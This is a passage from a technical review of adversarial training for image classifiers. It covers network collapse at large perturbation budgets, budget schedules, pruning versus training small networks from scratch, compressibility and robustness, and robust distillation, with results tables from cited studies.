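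Liu and colleagues proved a related result for linear classifiers with three or more classes. Above some budget, setting every weight to zero minimizes the adversarial loss. Their proof requires a convex loss, so it doesn't apply to deep networks, whose loss is not convex. Training a deep network can get stuck at the constant classifier even though much better solutions exist.

### From the linear case to the MNIST collapse

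Ye and colleagues found that the collapsed score of 11.35% on MNIST corresponds to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions would still reduce the loss. The score equals the share of ones among the test digits. One is also the most common digit in the training set, so a network that ignores the image and learns only how common each digit is will always answer "one", and no attack can change its answer. The same $w=1$ network reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so the failure was specific to adversarial training.

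Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest why training moves towards this constant answer. Their MNIST networks with random weights had an average loss of 2.303 on clean images and 2.343 on images attacked with a budget of 0.4. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of $\log 10\approx2.303$, with or without an attack. At the start of training, a network can therefore lower its adversarial loss just by responding less to the image.

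Most of the small networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every image is "dead" and gets no gradient. Adversarial training tends to produce more dead units than ordinary training, because perturbing the image doesn't change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the layers after it receive the same input for every image and the layers before it stop learning, so a small network may be unable to recover. Liu and colleagues point out that this usually happens in narrow networks trained with large perturbation budgets.

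Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each filter in a layer died independently with a probability of one half. In the $w=1$ network, both filters in the first layer would die in a quarter of training runs. At $w=16$, the first layer has 32 filters, and the chance that all of them would die is less than one in four billion. Real filters don't die independently, but a wide layer still has many more chances to keep one alive.

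This may also explain which of Ye and colleagues' initialization schemes worked. Nearly all the successful runs used uniform random weights and the Adam optimizer. The paper doesn't give the range of these weights, but its names for the schemes match those in the software library PyTorch, where the default range is 0 to 1. If the team used this default, every weight would have started out positive and no unit would have been dead. But the same scheme failed with the other two optimizer settings, so good initial weights were not enough.

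Pruning can't undo a collapse, as the failed $w=2$ parent showed. The large networks that produced good small ones had all learned to classify digits before pruning. This supports the view that the extra width helps early in training, by keeping the network from getting stuck as a constant classifier.

### How large budgets make training harder

Larger networks also train poorly with large perturbation budgets. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 weight updates of a half-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved more slowly from their starting values, and the training error took longer to fall.

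At the end of training they found the opposite problem. With ordinary training the gradient was almost zero over the last 2,000 updates, but with adversarial training it stayed large, and more so at larger budgets. They traced this to sudden changes in the worst-case perturbation. For two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they proved that

$$\left\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\right\|\le A\left\|\theta_1-\theta_2\right\|+2\varepsilon B$$

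where $A$ and $B$ measure how quickly the gradient changes with the weights and with the image. In ordinary training $\varepsilon$ is zero, so two nearly identical networks have nearly identical gradients. In adversarial training their gradients can differ by up to $2\varepsilon B$, however similar their weights are, because a tiny change in the weights can make a completely different perturbation the worst one.

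The linear classifier has such a jump at $w=0$, because the attack pushes a pixel in the opposite direction when the pixel's weight changes sign. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single training example at $x=1$ and budgets of 0.6 and 1.2. By the condition derived above, the constant classifier is optimal at 1.2 but not at 0.6.

They also measured the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, using the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). These eigenvalues grew with the budget on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so adversarial training ended in sharper minima. Moving the weights a short way along the most sharply curved direction changed the adversarial examples considerably and raised robust error steeply, while moving them the same distance in a random direction changed little. Adversarially trained networks were also harder to connect by a path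 of low loss than ordinarily trained ones, which suggests that an optimizer has more trouble moving from a mediocre solution to a better one.

Greater width doesn't always solve these problems. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) compares three sizes of Wide ResNet trained with TRADES to distinguish CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, birds and ships. The larger networks reached a lower training loss only at the smallest perturbation budget shown. At larger budgets the benefit generally disappeared, and training often did no better than random guessing. Using a large network therefore helps avoid the constant classifier only within a certain range of budgets.

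These measurements mostly vary the budget rather than network size. They make it plausible that small networks reach worse solutions even when they don't collapse, but they don't show that this causes the remaining gap of a few points. Comparing adversarial loss on the training images would help identify the cause. If training fails to find good solutions, a network trained from scratch should have a higher training loss than a pruned network of the same shape. If the training losses are equal and the pruned network is more robust only on test images, the cause is generalization. Ye and colleagues didn't report training losses for the pairs of networks that trained successfully.

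### Raising the budget gradually

If large budgets keep a network from getting started, training could begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues tested two schedules of this kind. In the linear version, the budget in epoch $e$ is

$$\varepsilon(e)=\min\left(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\;\varepsilon_{\max}\frac{e}{D}\right)$$

where $D$ is the length of the schedule in epochs. They set $\varepsilon_{\max}$ to twice the target, so the budget reached its final value halfway through and stayed there. The other schedule follows a cosine curve, which rises slowly at first. Neither adds any computation.

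The researchers tried this on MNIST with the same family of networks Ye and colleagues had used, but with a budget of 0.4 instead of 0.3. Training failed at $w=2$ and $w=4$ with a constant budget but succeeded at both widths with either schedule, although the paper shows the resulting accuracy only in a chart. Ye and colleagues had successfully trained the $w=4$ network at a constant budget of 0.3, so the width at which networks collapse depends on the budget. Since a schedule prevents the collapse without adding weights, a lack of capacity can't explain the failures at these two widths.

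The linear schedule also helped larger networks, though by a smaller amount. Each cell in the table gives the result with a constant budget, then with the linear schedule.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD with 100 steps | Robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, $w=16$, MNIST | 98.44 → 98.94 | 89.14 → 91.21 | 84.82 → 86.09 |
| VGG, $w=8$, CIFAR-10 | 71.75 → 76.44 | 43.81 → 44.12 | 41.82 → 42.26 |
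| ResNet-18, $w=8$, CIFAR-10 | 81.38 → 81.45 | 45.03 → 46.59 | 42.74 → 44.31 |

The ResNet-18's gain of about 1.6 points is many times the variation between runs, but the VGG's gains in robustness are too small to be sure of. Restarting the schedule twice and combining the three networks saved along the way gave even better results, but the combination is three times as large, so it doesn't help when size is the limit.

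Gradually raising the learning rate worked less well than gradually raising the perturbation budget. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues kept the budget constant and raised the learning rate over the first ten epochs. At the lowest of three final learning rates, the networks were less robust than with a budget schedule. At the other two, some runs did well and others failed to train. Small early perturbations therefore seem to matter, not just small early steps.

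Nobody seems to have compared small networks trained with such a schedule with pruned networks of the same size. The closest comparison uses the half-width ResNet-18, which both teams trained on CIFAR-10. With the schedule, Liu and colleagues raised its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.0% to 46.5%. Ye and colleagues raised it from 47.3% to 48.0% by pruning a full-width network. The schedule gave the larger gain but started from a weaker baseline, so it may have fixed problems that the other team's training didn't have. Ye and colleagues also reported the checkpoint that did best on the test images, while Liu and colleagues reported the final one.

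The most informative missing experiment is to train the $w=1$ MNIST network with a schedule at a budget of 0.3. If it reached the pruned network's 92%, a large network would be unnecessary even where pruning appears to help most. If it trained but stayed several points behind, starting with a large network would have to provide some benefit beyond avoiding the constant classifier.

### Convergence theorems for wide networks

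Theory also offers some support for the idea that very wide networks avoid these problems. Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training converges if the network is wide enough. For a ReLU network with $H$ layers of $m$ units each, they required a width of at least the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\tau^7},\;d^2\right)$$

Here $R$ sets how far the weights may move from their initial values, and $\tau$ is the allowed error. After each step, the algorithm pulls the weights back if they have left the allowed region. With high probability, the training loss against the attack used in training comes within $\tau$ of the lowest worst-case loss that any weights in that region can achieve. The same result holds without pulling the weights back for two-layer networks with smooth units and width of order $R^4/\tau^2$.

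This guarantee is useful only if the allowed region contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues proved that it does for two-layer networks, under an assumption about which functions very wide networks can approximate. But $R$ then depends on the data, which can make the required width very large. In the case they worked out in full, this width grows exponentially with the input dimension.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on dimension for two-layer ReLU networks. They scaled all images to length 1 and assumed that any two are at least $\delta$ apart, while the attack can move an image by at most $r$. With $\gamma=\delta(\delta-2r)$, a width that is polynomial in

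$$d\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\frac n\tau\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

is enough for adversarial training to bring the training loss under attack down to $\tau$.

"Polynomial" can still mean extremely large. With 50,000 images, an allowed loss of 0.1 and an attack radius of 0.05, $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$ is about 14,000 if the images are about 1.22 apart, as random points would be. If the two closest images are 0.3 apart, it is about $10^{95}$. In the theorem of Gao and colleagues, the $d^2$ term alone comes to more than 600,000 units per layer for MNIST, ignoring constants, while the largest MNIST network that Ye and colleagues trained has 1,024 hidden units.

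These theorems give widths that are sufficient for training to succeed, so they don't imply that narrow networks must fail. They also concern loss on the training images, whereas the comparisons between pruned networks and networks trained from scratch measure accuracy on new images. Gao and colleagues note that extra capacity appears to help robust training much more than robust generalization.

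The theorems don't cover pruning either. Ye and colleagues' explanation that large networks converge well rests on similar theorems for ordinary training. It requires the large network to find a robust solution, and that solution to remain robust after most of the network is removed. The convergence theorems address only the first requirement. Gao and colleagues' existence proof gives little reason to expect the second, because it approximates a robust function by averaging over many random units, and a random subset of those units should do about as well as a network that was narrower from the start. To do better, pruning has to select units or weights that are more useful than average, and the theorems don't explain how it would do so.

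## Evidence that pruning acts as regularization

Pruning could also act as regularization, meaning that it limits overfitting. A pruned network could then be more robust than one trained from scratch, even if it fits the training images no better. Some pruned networks are more robust than the networks they were pruned from, which hints at such an effect, but extra training could explain most of these gains. Training a network to depend on a few filters can also make it less robust, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

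The hypothesis has two versions. In the first, *implicit regularization*, gradient descent leads a large network to a simple or flat solution without any explicit penalty, and pruning preserves that solution. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In the second, *regularization by removal*, a network with fewer weights is less able to memorize its training images. Removal could make a pruned network more robust than its parent, but it can't easily explain why a pruned network would be more robust than one trained from scratch with just as few weights.

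Let $T$ be a network's robust accuracy on the training images, $R$ its robust accuracy on test images, and $G=T-R$ the gap between them. The pruned network's advantage is then

$$R_{\text{pruned}}-R_{\text{scratch}}=(T_{\text{pruned}}-T_{\text{scratch}})+(G_{\text{scratch}}-G_{\text{pruned}})$$

Easier optimization would increase the first bracket, and regularization the second.

| Explanation | Pruned network's training loss under attack | Pruned network's gap |
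|---|---|---|
| Easier optimization | Lower than the scratch baseline's | Similar to the scratch baseline's, or larger |
| Implicit regularization | Similar to the scratch baseline's | Smaller than the scratch baseline's |
| Regularization by removal | Higher than the parent's, similar to the scratch baseline's | Smaller than the parent's, similar to the scratch baseline's |

A small gap between training and test robustness isn't enough to show that pruning acts as regularization, because a network that has barely learned the training images also has a small gap. The networks being compared must also have similar training robustness.

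### Robust overfitting and flat solutions

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) give a typical example of robust overfitting, the late fall in robust test accuracy during adversarial training, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 52.8% around epoch 103, then fell to about 44%. Meanwhile, robust accuracy on the training images climbed to 84%, about 40 points above the test figure. With ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images is always below 10 points.

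The team also measured how much the adversarial loss rose when they moved the weights in random directions, generating new adversarial examples after each move. The solution was flat before the peak and became sharper as the gap grew. Several improved forms of adversarial training produced flatter solutions and smaller gaps than the standard method.

To test whether flatness itself reduces the gap, Wu and colleagues trained networks to withstand changes to their weights as well as to their images:

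$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here $v_l$ is the change to the weights $w_l$ of layer $l$, and $\gamma$ limits its relative size, usually to 0.5% or 1%. For each batch, adversarial weight perturbation goes through four steps:

1. Perturb the images with PGD.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch.
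3. Compute the training gradient at the moved weights.
4. Undo the move and apply that gradient to the original weights.

This added about 8% to the training time. It raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.8% to 55.4% and nearly eliminated the drop in robust accuracy late in training. On SVHN, the best robust accuracy rose from 53.4% to 59.1%, and the final robust accuracy rose from 44.5% to 55.9%. The gains also held under AutoAttack, where a Wide ResNet improved from 52.6% to 54.0%.

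This is good evidence that flatter solutions can generalize better, but only if the network still fits the training images. With $\gamma$ at 2%, the solution was flatter and the gap smaller than at lower settings, but both training and test robustness fell. Stopping training early also gave a very flat solution, but training robustness was only 60%.

Wu and colleagues didn't prune any networks, and the weight changes they tested were much smaller than those caused by pruning. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centered on zero, removing the smallest 90% changes the weights by about 75% of their norm, which is 150 times the usual limit of 0.5%. A solution that is flat at the smaller scale can therefore still fail after pruning. Most of the ResNets that Ye and colleagues pruned after training failed without retraining. Adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets also tends to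 produce sharper solutions, so a robust large network isn't necessarily at a flat solution before it is pruned.

They also tried adding an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, to adversarial training. The penalty did no better than stopping early, so shrinking weights towards zero isn't enough to improve on a well-chosen checkpoint.

### Pruned networks that beat their parents

If pruning limits overfitting, a pruned network should sometimes be more robust than the original network. Sehwag and colleagues found a few such cases with HYDRA and suggested that pruning had improved generalization. The table compares the original networks with pruned networks that kept 10% of their weights. The certified results count only images proven to be classified correctly under every perturbation up to 2/255. The training method, CROWN-IBP, computes a range for each unit's output that covers all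 such perturbations.

| Training | Data and network | Parent | Smallest 90% of weights removed | HYDRA, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | SVHN, Wide ResNet | 60.1 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| | SVHN, VGG-16 | 53.5 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 49.5 |
| Certified | SVHN, larger network | 47.1 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| | SVHN, smaller network | 40.8 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
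| | CIFAR-10, larger network | 45.5 | 46.9 | 47.0 |
| | CIFAR-10, smaller network | 42.0 | 42.4 | 42.9 |

With adversarial training, only one of the four HYDRA networks had higher robust accuracy than its parent, by 2.7 points. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 93.5% to 94.4%. But pruning the same parent by removing its smallest weights produced a network slightly less robust than the parent. The gain therefore depended on which weights HYDRA kept, not just on how many it removed.

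HYDRA's mask search may have undone robust overfitting in the parent network, because the search is itself a form of adversarial training and restarts at the initial learning rate of 0.1. The gain must have appeared during this search, because fine-tuning then made the pruned network slightly worse. Overfitting can also be severe on SVHN, where Wu and colleagues found a nine-point fall late in training. Running the same search while keeping nearly all the weights would test whether the sparsity mattered.

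Certified training gave gains in three of the four cases, even when the team simply removed the smallest weights. However, a second table in the paper suggests that sparsity wasn't the cause. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, it gives these results at different pruning ratios:

| Weights removed | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 45.5 | 46.1 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

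The 90% result is 46.1% here and 47.0% in the other table, so the size of the gain is uncertain. More importantly, removing a tenth of the weights helped as much as removing nine tenths. If having fewer weights reduced overfitting, the gain should depend on how many were removed. A simpler explanation is that all the pruned networks had extra training during the mask search and fine-tuning. A fair comparison would give the parent network the same extra training.

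Some of the Flying Bird networks in *Sparsity Winning Twice* slightly outperformed the unpruned network after the same number of epochs. This is better evidence that sparsity has a small benefit, but it doesn't support training a large dense network first.

### Sparsity without adversarial training

Some earlier studies suggested that pruning makes networks more robust even without adversarial training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, supported this with a theorem about the Lipschitz constant. Suppose that a network gives the correct class a score of $z_y$ and another class $k$ a score of $z_k$. If $L_k$ is the largest rate at which the difference can change near the image, no perturbation smaller than

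$$\min_{k\ne y}\frac{z_y-z_k}{L_k}$$

can change the answer, as long as it stays within the region where $L_k$ applies. The theorem says that if each connection in layer $j$ disappears at random with probability $\alpha_j$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L_k]\le c\,\bigl(1-\eta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{d-1})\bigr)$$

where $c$ depends on the original weights and $\eta$ grows with every $\alpha_j$. A sparser network therefore has a lower upper limit on its expected sensitivity.

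The theorem, however, gives little reason to expect a working pruned network to be more robust. In the proof, the term $\eta$ comes from the chance that every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero, which turns the network into a constant classifier that no longer responds to the image. This chance is negligible at ordinary sparsity. If 90% of connections are removed at random, a unit with 300 inputs loses all of them with a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. The theorem also does not account for retraining or any fall in the score difference $z_y-z_k$.

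In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues found that robustness rose with moderate sparsity and fell once the networks became too sparse. They used two fast attacks that limit the change to each pixel and two that search for a perturbation with a small Euclidean size. The results for very sparse networks depended on the attack. A fully connected MNIST network with 98% of its weights removed had 38.2% accuracy under a single-step attack, compared with 26.6% for the dense version. But the average size of the perturbation needed to fool it was 1.11, compared with 1.39 for the dense version.

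Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, made a similar claim for removing filters and layers. They trained and fine-tuned only on clean images. Under a single-step attack with a budget of 8/255, removing about 10% of a ResNet-56's filters raised its accuracy from 21.6% to 25.3%, but filter pruning lowered a VGG-16's accuracy by 2.2 points. They didn't test with PGD, which usually reduces normally trained networks to almost zero accuracy at that budget, as it did with the VGG-16 in the HYDRA experiments.

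In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) checked such claims more thoroughly. They combined nine pruning methods with four architectures and three strong attacks, averaging each result over five training runs. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes and pruned by removing the smallest weights across the whole network. The attack is PGD with 40 steps and a budget of only 1/255.

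| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.57 | 34.77 |
| 50% | 86.21 | 37.73 |
| 75% | 86.58 | 34.69 |
| 87.5% | 86.82 | 25.78 |
| 93.75% | 86.01 | 15.78 |

Removing half of the weights raised robust accuracy by three points, which could be chance because the test used only 256 images. With 93.75% of the weights removed, robust accuracy had fallen by more than half, although clean accuracy was slightly above its starting value. Pruning can thus improve ordinary generalization and damage robustness in the same network. Some filter-pruned networks stayed more robust than the unpruned one against an attack limited by Euclidean distance, even at higher pruning ratios. But there is no sign that the heavy pruning used to make small networks adds robustness to attacks limited per pixel.

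### How compressibility can reduce robustness

Barsbey and colleagues give a reason why simpler solutions could be less robust in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. A network is easy to prune if a few filters hold most of its weight, and easy to approximate with smaller matrices if a few singular values are much larger than the rest. Both forms of structured compressibility can leave the network highly sensitive to a few kinds of change in its input.

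Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$. Each singular value belongs to a direction in the input, and a perturbation in that direction grows or shrinks by that factor. An attack does best to use the direction with the largest value, $\sigma_1$. If $h$ is the width of the layer and its $k$ largest singular values hold all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the total, then

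$$\sigma_1\le\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\,\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

where $\beta$ measures how unequal the $k$ largest values are, and $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. (This $\epsilon$ isn't the perturbation budget.) The bound rises as $k$ falls.

For example, take a layer of width 100 with $\|W\|_F=10$, and let $k$ equal singular values share all of its strength.

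| Non-zero singular values, $k$ | Size of each | Upper bound on the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

The largest singular value rises tenfold from the first row to the last, while the upper bound rises a hundredfold, so the bound overstates the danger. Barsbey and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which matches the true value in every row. Concentration does increase a layer's greatest sensitivity if the overall size of its weights stays fixed.

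They proved a similar result for perturbations limited per pixel. This bound depends on the neuron with the largest sum of absolute weights. It rises when a few neurons dominate and falls when each neuron has only a few large weights. Unstructured sparsity can therefore help, and in a test on MNIST, an L1 penalty compensated for the harm from concentrating weight in a few neurons. So the argument applies mainly to filter pruning, much less to methods such as HYDRA that remove individual weights.

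For a whole network, the researchers multiplied the bounds for all layers, then corrected for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. If $\hat L$ is the result and $C$ the weights of the final layer, a classifier with two classes satisfies

$$\text{adversarial loss}\;\le\;\text{clean loss}+\varepsilon\,\hat L\,\|C\|_1$$

for per-pixel perturbations. They checked the corresponding bound for Euclidean distance on small MNIST networks. It was about ten times too high, but its correlation with the measured difference in loss was 0.947.

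In most of the experiments, the researchers increased compressibility with a training penalty and attacked the network before pruning it, which separates the effect of compressibility from damage done by pruning. When they fine-tuned a Swin Transformer on SVHN with a strong penalty, clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but robust accuracy fell from 38.4% to 8.3%. Weaker penalties sometimes helped slightly in other networks, partly because they also made the weights smaller.

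In a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robustness was higher overall but still fell as compressibility rose. Only half of the images in each batch were adversarial, so training entirely on perturbed images might control the sensitive directions better. Barsbey and colleagues also found that compressible networks were more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that work on many images, as one would expect if the same few directions matter for every image.

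Implicit regularization can also reduce robustness. In another MNIST test, raising the learning rate instead of adding a penalty improved robustness at first, but the benefit quickly disappeared once the network became more compressible. The kind of simplicity that lets a large network survive filter pruning may therefore make it less robust.

Compressibility can still be useful when the final network has to be small. When filters were pruned from two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the one trained to be compressible never matched the unpruned ordinary network, but at high pruning ratios it kept much more of its clean and robust accuracy than the ordinary one did. Limiting the differences between the largest filters and adjusting the pruning ratio for each layer helped further. HARP, one of the strongest methods in the AutoAttack benchmark, also produced layers with lower sensitivity than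 uniform pruning did, although it doesn't aim for this directly.

### Comparisons at equal size

The bound of Barsbey and colleagues doesn't predict whether a pruned network or a network of the same size trained from scratch would be more robust. After pruning removes the weak filters, the two networks have equally narrow layers. Either could have the larger weights or the more unequal filters, so someone would have to measure these properties in both networks.

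To compare networks of equal size, Jordao and Pedrini trained the pruned ResNet-56 architecture from random weights, again on clean images. Under the single-step attack, one version gained 3.64 points over the full network and another gained 1.64, compared with 3.68 for the fine-tuned pruned network. The two versions trained for different numbers of epochs, but the paper's labels don't make clear which trained longer. Either way, the smaller architecture could produce nearly the whole gain when trained from scratch. The paper doesn't report training accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show whether less overfitting caused the gain.

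The main comparisons of adversarially trained networks also can't separate regularization from easier optimization, because neither Ye and colleagues nor Sehwag and colleagues report training losses for the networks they compared.

Indirect evidence suggests that regularization plays a small part in pruning's gains over small dense networks. Small dense networks usually have trouble fitting the training images. In the 2017 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the narrow ResNet fitted them much less closely than the wide one, so it had far less overfitting to correct. Ye and colleagues compared each network's best checkpoint, so late overfitting can't explain much of their pruned ResNets' lead.

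## Small networks trained with teachers, more data or gradual growth

A small network can start from random weights and learn from a large robust network by imitating its outputs. Other methods don't use a large classifier. They train the small network on more images, stabilize its training, or start with an even smaller network and add to it. If such methods can match the robustness of pruned networks, a small network doesn't need to inherit a large network's weights or mask.

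On CIFAR-10, imitating a teacher network, adding images and stabilizing training each raised the robust accuracy of networks with 2 to 13 million weights by roughly two to nine points. Pruning usually gained no more than that over small dense networks that trained properly. Gradual growth itself added very little.

### Learning from a large network's answers

In knowledge distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a trained network (the teacher). The teacher might give a picture 70% for "cat" and 20% for "dog", which carries more information than the label alone. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, combined this with adversarial training by minimizing

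$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S^t(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\right)+(1-\alpha)\,L\left(S^t(x),\,y\right)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the student, $T$ is the teacher, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The temperature $t$ divides the scores before they become probabilities, which spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes. The attack chooses $\delta$ to raise the student's ordinary loss. The student is then trained to give the perturbed image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. On CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so the labels affected training only through the attack.

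Their main student was MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones, with 2.3 million weights. The table shows its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD after training with different teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's weights | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain adversarial training) | – | – | 46.90 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 46.90 | 47.95 |
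| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 44.46 | 50.22 |
| Wide ResNet | 46.2 million | 56.61 | 50.42 |

The ResNet-18 teacher was less robust than a MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher, yet it raised the student's robust accuracy by 3.3 points. A teacher four times as large and 12 points more robust added only another 0.2 points. The student's gain therefore comes from more than copying the teacher's robustness. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the same student's robust accuracy from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to its teacher's 28.36%.

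Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the labels from the attack as well. Their method, RSLAD, minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x),T(x)\right)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x'),T(x)\right)$$

where the attack picks the perturbed image $x'$ that moves the student's answer furthest from the teacher's answer on the clean image. They tested it with AutoAttack.

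| Data | Student | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | Method of Goldblum and colleagues | RSLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 45.83 | 49.23 | 49.19 | 51.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 46.32 | 47.17 | 48.34 | 50.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 21.79 | 23.94 | 25.65 | 26.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 24.71 | 24.16 | 25.53 | 26.12 |

RSLAD gained 1.4 to 5.7 points over plain adversarial training, but only 1.4 to 3.0 over the better of the two methods without a teacher. It also used 300 epochs of training, while those two used 100. When Zi and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 baselines for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, TRADES rose slightly to 49.50% and plain adversarial training fell to 44.73%, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

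Most of RSLAD's 2.3-point gain over TRADES didn't require a large teacher. A ResNet-18 taught by another ResNet-18 reached 50.75%, a gain of 1.5 points. The best teacher was a Wide ResNet about four times the student's size. The largest, a Wide ResNet with more than 250 million weights, gave 50.27%, slightly worse than the ResNet-18 teacher. These are small differences between what appear to be single runs, but they don't suggest that a teacher's extra capacity helps the student much.

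The teacher's robustness matters more. With a normally trained teacher, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell to 42.87%. Spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes, without any teacher, gave 47.88%.

### When strong teachers fail

More robust teachers have since become available, but they don't always produce more robust students. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with teachers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, except in the last column, which gives the drop in the student's PGD accuracy from its peak to the end of training.

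| Teacher | Teacher's weights | Teacher | Student | Late fall in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 |
| Wide ResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 |

TRADES without a teacher gave 46.46% in the same study, so two of the teachers made the result worse. The difference in size between teacher and student can't fully explain this, because the smallest teacher gave the worst result and one with 267 million weights gave a good one.

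Lee and Chung found that the harmful teachers were almost certain of their answers even on images perturbed to fool the student. These teachers' probabilities differ little from ordinary labels, so the student overfits. Mixing the true labels into a good teacher's answers made the students' predictions vary more with the choice of training images, which supports this explanation. To reduce the overfitting, Lee and Chung weighted each image by the teacher's uncertainty about its perturbed version. This raised the student of the most robust teacher to about 50.3%, and the best student in the study reached 52.69%.

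That is only 1.2 points above the ResNet-18 that Zi and colleagues trained with RSLAD in 2021. The gain over TRADES was larger, at 6.2 points, partly because Lee and Chung's TRADES baseline was almost three points weaker than that of Zi and colleagues. Distillation helped more on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where the new method reached 23.42%, compared with 13.33% for TRADES.

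*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes a theory of these failures for a two-layer network and tests it on real images. Some training images are too hard for the student to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student memorizes noise to match its answers, whereas an uncertain teacher lets the student ignore the noise and learn only features that generalize to new images. In this account, a good teacher helps by limiting overfitting, so its size matters less than how confident it is about the hard images.

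### Pruning with the parent as teacher

A pruned network can also learn from a teacher, and its own parent is an obvious choice. Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, started with robust networks that other researchers had released. They pruned individual weights with ADMM while keeping the network's answers on clean images close to those of the original. For a pruned network $h$ and its unpruned parent $T$, they minimized

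$$\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(h^\tau(x),\,T^\tau(x)\right)\right]$$

subject to a limit on the number of weights in each layer, with $\tau$ as the temperature. They added a penalty that makes each layer's output depend less on the image and more on its label. Neither pruning nor fine-tuning used any adversarial images.

The parent network was a Wide ResNet-34-10 with 52.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Removing three quarters of its weights lowered this to 49.03%, and removing fifteen sixteenths lowered it to 43.33%. Pruning with the ordinary classification loss instead left 0% robust accuracy in both cases. On CIFAR-100, the method took about 9 hours on one GPU, compared with 17 hours when a fifth of the training images were adversarial.

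Goldblum and colleagues had also tried distillation on clean images alone, but their student started from random weights. Taught by a similar Wide ResNet, their MobileNetV2 reached only 21.69% robust accuracy under PGD. The pruned network of Jian and colleagues had only slightly more weights and reached 46.32% under a similar attack, even without the added penalty. The architectures and teachers differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that inherited weights matter a great deal when there is no adversarial training. With adversarial training, the same MobileNetV2 reached 50.42%. Inherited weights therefore seem to help more by saving training time than by providing robustness that a small network couldn't otherwise learn.

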